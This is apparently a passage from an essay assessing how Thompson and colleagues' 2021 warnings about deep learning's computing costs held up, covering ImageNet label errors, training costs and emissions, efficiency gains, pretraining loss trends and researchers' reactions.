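Besides cost, another possible reason is that many of ImageNet's labels are wrong. For *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), annotators relabeled 31,250 test images from 625 of the 1,000 categories. For about 14 percent of the images, the original label was not among the ones the annotators chose, or no ImageNet category fitted. EVA-02, which the researchers describe as the best model on ImageNet, agreed with the original labels 90.1 percent of the time, and 96.4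 percent of the time on images whose original label the annotators confirmed. Its 3.6 percent error rate on the confirmed images is below the article's target, although these images are probably also easier.

A model can score 90 percent even though 14 percent of the labels are bad, because it reproduces some of the labelling mistakes. On nearly 6 percent of the images, EVA-02 gave the original label where the annotators had rejected it, presumably because the training images contain similar errors. To reach 95 percent on the original labels, a model that matched every good label would still have to match nearly two-thirds of the bad ones. At that point, a lower error rate is a poor measure of how well a system recognises objects.

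Switching to a newer test doesn't necessarily help. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) estimates that test sets derived from ImageNet have 1.7 to 5.8 times ImageNet's rate of label errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines 10,980 difficult images, about half of them from ImageNet, and finds that 42 to 48 percent of the errors made by the five most accurate models are on images with suspect labels.

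Progress measured against the original labels did stop, as Thompson and his co-authors had warned it might, but this is poor evidence that computing costs stopped it. The power law they fitted sets no minimum error rate, whereas bad labels make the last few percentage points of accuracy nearly meaningless, however much is spent on computing.

### What developers trained instead

The largest training runs were for general-purpose language models, some of which can also classify images. In tests by Kisel and colleagues, OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o matched the original ImageNet labels 76 percent of the time and the corrected labels 82 percent of the time. It scored lower than the specialised classifiers, but OpenAI had not built it specifically to classify images.

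*Misinformation by Omission* (2025) criticises the "five cars" comparison as misleading for AI models in general, but points out that developers of large language models now typically report higher emissions than that 2019 estimate. Google reported 1,248 tonnes for its Gemma models, over four times the estimate, and Meta reported 11,390 tonnes for its Llama 3 models, 40 times the estimate.

Llama 3's emissions come to about 25 million pounds, a quarter of what the 2022 revision projected for 5 percent error on ImageNet and about 1/350 of the article's projection. By 2024, developers had thus come close to the lower estimate, with models that had far more uses than labelling photographs.

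The emissions also allow a rough estimate of the cost. GPT-3's training cost about $8,000 per tonne of CO₂, and the revision's projection implies about $22,000 per tonne. At those ratios, the Llama 3 models would have cost roughly $100 million to $250 million, though newer chips and cleaner power could change the result considerably. In 2020 Thompson told Synced that if the trend continued, training costs would rise from millions or tens of millions of dollars to hundreds of millions or billions. He also expected fewer and fewer researchers to be able to do such work.

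## The proposed remedies and the public response

Thompson and colleagues ended the article by surveying ways to make deep learning cheaper, and concluded that none yet saved enough. They considered training one system for many tasks "far from being realized", but this is the approach that has since changed the field most. They also expected that, without a breakthrough, the field would move back towards relying on human experts, but it has not.

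### Specialised chips and new kinds of hardware

Ordinary processors can run any program, but this flexibility makes them slower and less energy-efficient. A chip designed for the arithmetic of neural networks does more of that arithmetic per dollar and per watt. By 2021 developers had relied on this advantage for a decade, moving from ordinary processors to GPUs and then to chips such as Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). In the 2022 revision, Thompson and colleagues report that TPUs did 4.9 times as much computing per watt in 2020 as in 2017. They expected each further step of specialisation to bring a smaller gain.

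For the longer term, they looked to analog chips, which calculate with continuous electrical quantities instead of digits; neuromorphic chips, which imitate nerve cells; and optical and quantum computers. They wrote in 2021 that these had "yet to have much impact", and said much the same in 2022. This still seems true of training large models, since Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, write about training runs on hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

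The authors listed the TPU among the chips that had served the field well, and their remark about impact was only about analog, neuromorphic, optical and quantum hardware. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University misread this passage in AIhub's *Are deep learning's returns diminishing?* (2021), a published conversation among four AI researchers. He called the article "very misleading" about chips. As he remembered it, the authors had mentioned TPUs and then said that nobody was using them. He objected that Google used them for all its computing and would have paid at least ten times as much with standard GPUs.

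Chips have improved, but AI developers still need to buy more of them. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year, while the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. The second figure reflects larger sales as well as faster chips, so individual chips improve more slowly than that. If both trends continued and training runs stayed the same length, the largest run's share of new computing power would double each year, which can't go on for long.

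### Smaller networks

A smaller network needs fewer calculations each time someone uses it. Developers can get one by penalising complexity during training, so that many weights end up at or near zero. They can also train a large network and then "prune" the connections that contribute little, or use neural architecture search, in which a program tries many designs and keeps an efficient one. The first two methods require training a large network and the third requires training many networks, so Thompson and colleagues thought that such techniques did little to reduce the computation needed for training and often increased it. The revision cites one method that halved the computation and another that cut it eightfold on a particular language-processing network, both without much loss of performance.

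They may have underrated what this research could do for training. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that matching AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less training compute in 2019 than in 2012. They credit architecture search, sparsity (leaving out some of a network's connections or calculations), and several other changes. Still, that gain is small compared with the 10-million-fold growth in the computing used by the largest systems over the same years.

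The mixture-of-experts design, a later form of sparsity, uses only a few parts of the network to process each token. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Thompson's group at MIT estimates from other researchers' results that this design makes training about twice as efficient.

Developers of language models now often use more computation in training so that the model needs less in use. A small model can match a larger one if it learns from more text. This makes training less efficient, but every later answer takes less computation. Patel and Han report that frontier models are up to 100 times "overtrained" by the standard of Chinchilla, the DeepMind model that learned from about 20 tokens per parameter, which would mean up to 2,000 tokens per parameter. The saving also matters during development. After pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, developers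 use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers and learns from how good they are.

Reasoning models shift compute from training to answering. They write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, so each answer takes much more compute. The MIT group cites an estimate that the benefit is about the same as that of a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Savings in training therefore don't show whether total compute has fallen, especially for widely used models.

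### One system for many tasks

Thompson and colleagues called meta-learning an "up-and-coming technique" that could reduce training costs. Instead of training separate systems to recognise dogs, cats and cars, developers would train one system on all of them and use it many times. (The term often has a narrower meaning, in which a system learns how to learn new tasks quickly.)

Thompson and colleagues doubted that a single system for many tasks would work soon, because image-recognition systems coped badly with unfamiliar data. Andrei Barbu of MIT and his co-authors had shown that these systems relied heavily on objects being photographed from the usual angle and in the usual pose. When the same kinds of objects appeared in other poses, accuracy fell by nearly half, or 45 percent according to the revision. Benjamin Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, and others built new test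 sets that imitated the original data as closely as possible, and performance still dropped by 11 to 14 percent. Thompson and colleagues reasoned that if such small changes reduced performance this much, a system for many tasks might need an enormous amount of data.

That inference was right, but the amount of data was less of an obstacle than they thought. Developers of large language models collected the data and trained general models on it, which people then adapted or instructed to do many different tasks. Patel and Han write of hundreds of trillions of tokens of training data. The shift was already visible in the 2022 revision, where the best ImageNet system was CoCa. Its makers described it as an "image-text foundation model", meaning a general model that others can build on.

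Large pretrained models therefore delivered the hoped-for reuse. Most people who use AI for a new task no longer train a model from scratch, so the cost per task can be very low. But overall training costs did not fall as hoped, probably because a model with so many uses is worth spending far more on. Companies also train redundant models because each wants to own one, as Sabine Hauert, a roboticist at the University of Bristol, pointed out in the AIhub conversation. Dietterich replied that Google had already trained its own version of GPT-3, and he assumed Microsoft had too.

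### Expert knowledge and hybrid methods

Experts can reduce the computing a system needs by telling it which variables matter, but the system stops improving if the experts miss some. Neuro-symbolic methods try to avoid this trade-off by combining neural networks with explicit rules or concepts. To interpret a scene, for example, a system can build a symbolic description of it and reason about that description, which takes less data than learning everything from pixels.

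The revision also cites a comparison of methods for sorting texts into categories. Non-neural methods did better than neural ones when data were scarce but worse when data were plentiful. Switching to them made the work more than 23 times faster, with a 5 percent drop in performance. This is a good trade-off for many practical purposes, but not for someone who wants the most accurate system.

The prospect of a return to experts appealed to people who had doubts about deep learning. Mind Matters, which belongs to a centre that promotes "human exceptionalism", put it in the subheading of *Researchers: Is the Cost of Improving Deep Learning Sustainable?* and added that the human brain uses negligible power by comparison. Its summary is mostly accurate, but it wrongly gives the tenfold gain in performance, which would take 10,000 times the computing, as a tenfold gain in efficiency.

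Dave Raggett of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, sent the article to the consortium's cognitive AI group four days after it came out. Raggett (2021) quoted a commentator, Jacob Moore, who saw "a recipe for another so-called AI Winter" (a collapse of interest and funding) and thought neuro-symbolic methods might supply what was missing. Raggett was more optimistic. He was combining statistics with taxonomies of concepts to map words to meanings, and hoped to show that modest linguistic resources were enough to get language understanding started.

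The systems that came to lead the field took the opposite approach. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explains in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. He has a stake in this approach, but his account does describe how developers build the leading models. Expert-designed methods may still be better where data are scarce and the problem is well understood.

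### How fast efficiency has improved

The February 2026 version of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of efficiency gains in language models. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed at a fourfold gain per year, and an MIT study estimated about threefold. The three estimates are close, and all show faster progress than the tenfold gain in three years that Thompson and colleagues found for ImageNet. But the MIT study measured savings in using models, not in training them, based on falling prices corrected for cheaper hardware.

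A well-known example is R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In its *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, Epoch AI notes that R1 matched OpenAI's o1, presumably at a fraction of the development cost, and treats this as part of a normal trend in which models become three times cheaper to develop each year.

Earlier research co-written by Thompson had estimated that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Thompson's group tried to find out where those gains had come from. The group took a small transformer, replaced its modern components one at a time, and measured how much more computing it needed to reach the same loss. Most replacements less than doubled the computing needed. Multiplied together, the individual gains implied a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, an older type of network, but the combined gain was only 7.9-fold.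 This supports the suspicion in the 2022 revision that combining many modest remedies would not be enough.

Results differ at larger scales. Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2023, the group could account for a gain of about 3,360-fold, including a 352-fold gain from the switch from LSTMs to transformers. This is a long extrapolation, since the largest network in these experiments had 29 million parameters. Efficiency figures also depend heavily on the starting point. Mixture-of-experts models seem to become 63 percent more efficient every year as computing grows when compared with LSTMs, but they bring only a one-time twofold gain over ordinary transformers. A trend of "threefold a year" is therefore a poor guide to the gains that developers already using the best methods can expect.

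The article didn't propose careful selection of training data, which may have saved more computing than better model design. Patel and Han trained small models using different combinations of public model designs and data sets from each year from 2019 to 2025. With a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, better data reduced the computing needed for a given performance 12-fold, and better models reduced it 3.7-fold. The 2019 data set consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, compilers of data sets were training classifiers to predict which texts would improve a model.

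If the two gains multiply, they come to about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than a doubling each year. That is well below the estimates for the field, which would make sense if the gains are larger at scale. Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for big models, which have room for a lot of mediocre text, and that better designs may have helped mainly by making very large training runs possible.

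### The faster fall in loss in 2026

In November 2026 Pachocki published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on internal code that the company had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. Under a fixed power law, the decline would slow if computing grew steadily.

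This does not refute the article. The data show loss by date, not by computing used, so we can't tell from them whether OpenAI needed less computing for each improvement or used much more. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that it was a mixture of both. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the average over the whole period is a better guide to the future than the recent slope.

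Some also question the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that the figures may not allow for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. He also relays the researcher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artefact, but doubts that it is. Raschka (2026) thinks the data support the claim in his title, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

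The flat part of the curve is just as relevant to the article. Mowshowitz points out that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, largely because of reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss can't measure such gains because it describes the model before reinforcement learning.

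Developers thus found another way to improve performance with more computing when the first one stalled, but it also had limits. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic indicated in early 2025 that they could keep up their growth rate in reinforcement learning for only one or two more years before running short of computing infrastructure.

Overall progress did not slow down. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, driven by reasoning models.

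### What other researchers expected

Dietterich agreed with the article that adding computation was "definitely hitting diminishing returns", but thought this was temporary. In his view, researchers were using brute force because they didn't understand why deep learning worked, and with a theory, they would know what they could leave out. He said he would be amazed if people were still spending "this kind of money" in ten years, and that even DeepMind didn't want to pay $10 million for a graph in a paper.

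Half of the ten years have passed, and spending has gone up. Training the Llama 3 models probably cost $100 million or more. Reaching a fixed level of performance now takes much less computing, but researchers seem to have achieved this mainly by experiment. Among the gains that the MIT group measured, the rule for balancing model size and data is perhaps the closest to a theory, but even that is a curve fitted to training runs, and it accounts for a factor of only 3.7. Dietterich's practical suggestion, that anyone without an urgent need should wait a couple of years for the techniques to improve, has held up better. With Epoch AI's halving time of eight months, a two-year wait cuts the computing needed to an eighth.

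Stephen Hanson of Rutgers University called the article "way too premature" and did not expect an AI winter. No winter came, though Thompson and colleagues had warned only of much slower progress. Hanson also expected costs to fall as people learned to make networks smaller. He mentioned the "lottery ticket" idea, that a large network contains a small one that could do as well if trained alone. The cost of a given result did fall, but the gains that the MIT group measured don't include any from that idea.

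Sarit Kraus of Bar-Ilan University was more concerned about researchers. A doctoral student with a promising algorithm has to run a huge number of experiments to show that it beats older ones, and Kraus had heard that reproducing one graph from a DeepMind paper would cost about $100,000. Dietterich answered that some sciences need supercomputers, such as weather forecasting and fusion research. Kraus replied that those are specific problems, whereas people use deep learning for almost everything. The MIT results make this worry more serious, because if the most valuable methods show little benefit at small scale, a student with a small budget may be unable to show that a new method is any good.

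Hauert asked whether AI might save more energy than it uses, for instance if better weather forecasts let people heat their homes less. Gwern Branwen had made a similar point, but neither gave figures.

### The inference about AI risk

In July 2020 a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, argued that if further progress was as expensive as the preprint indicated, AI capable of threatening humanity's survival was less near than recent achievements suggested. The preprint did not draw this conclusion itself. The post claimed only that such AI was "not obviously very near term", because costs would slow progress unless there was significant effort or innovation.

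Developers then both paid for far larger training runs and found better methods, so high costs were a weaker reason for reassurance than they had seemed. AI systems may now be helping to find those methods. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, where the cause is plausibly AI and not more computing. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from the public version of a METR report that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

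Even so, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that a shortage of computing power could limit what developers gain from a sudden leap in algorithms.
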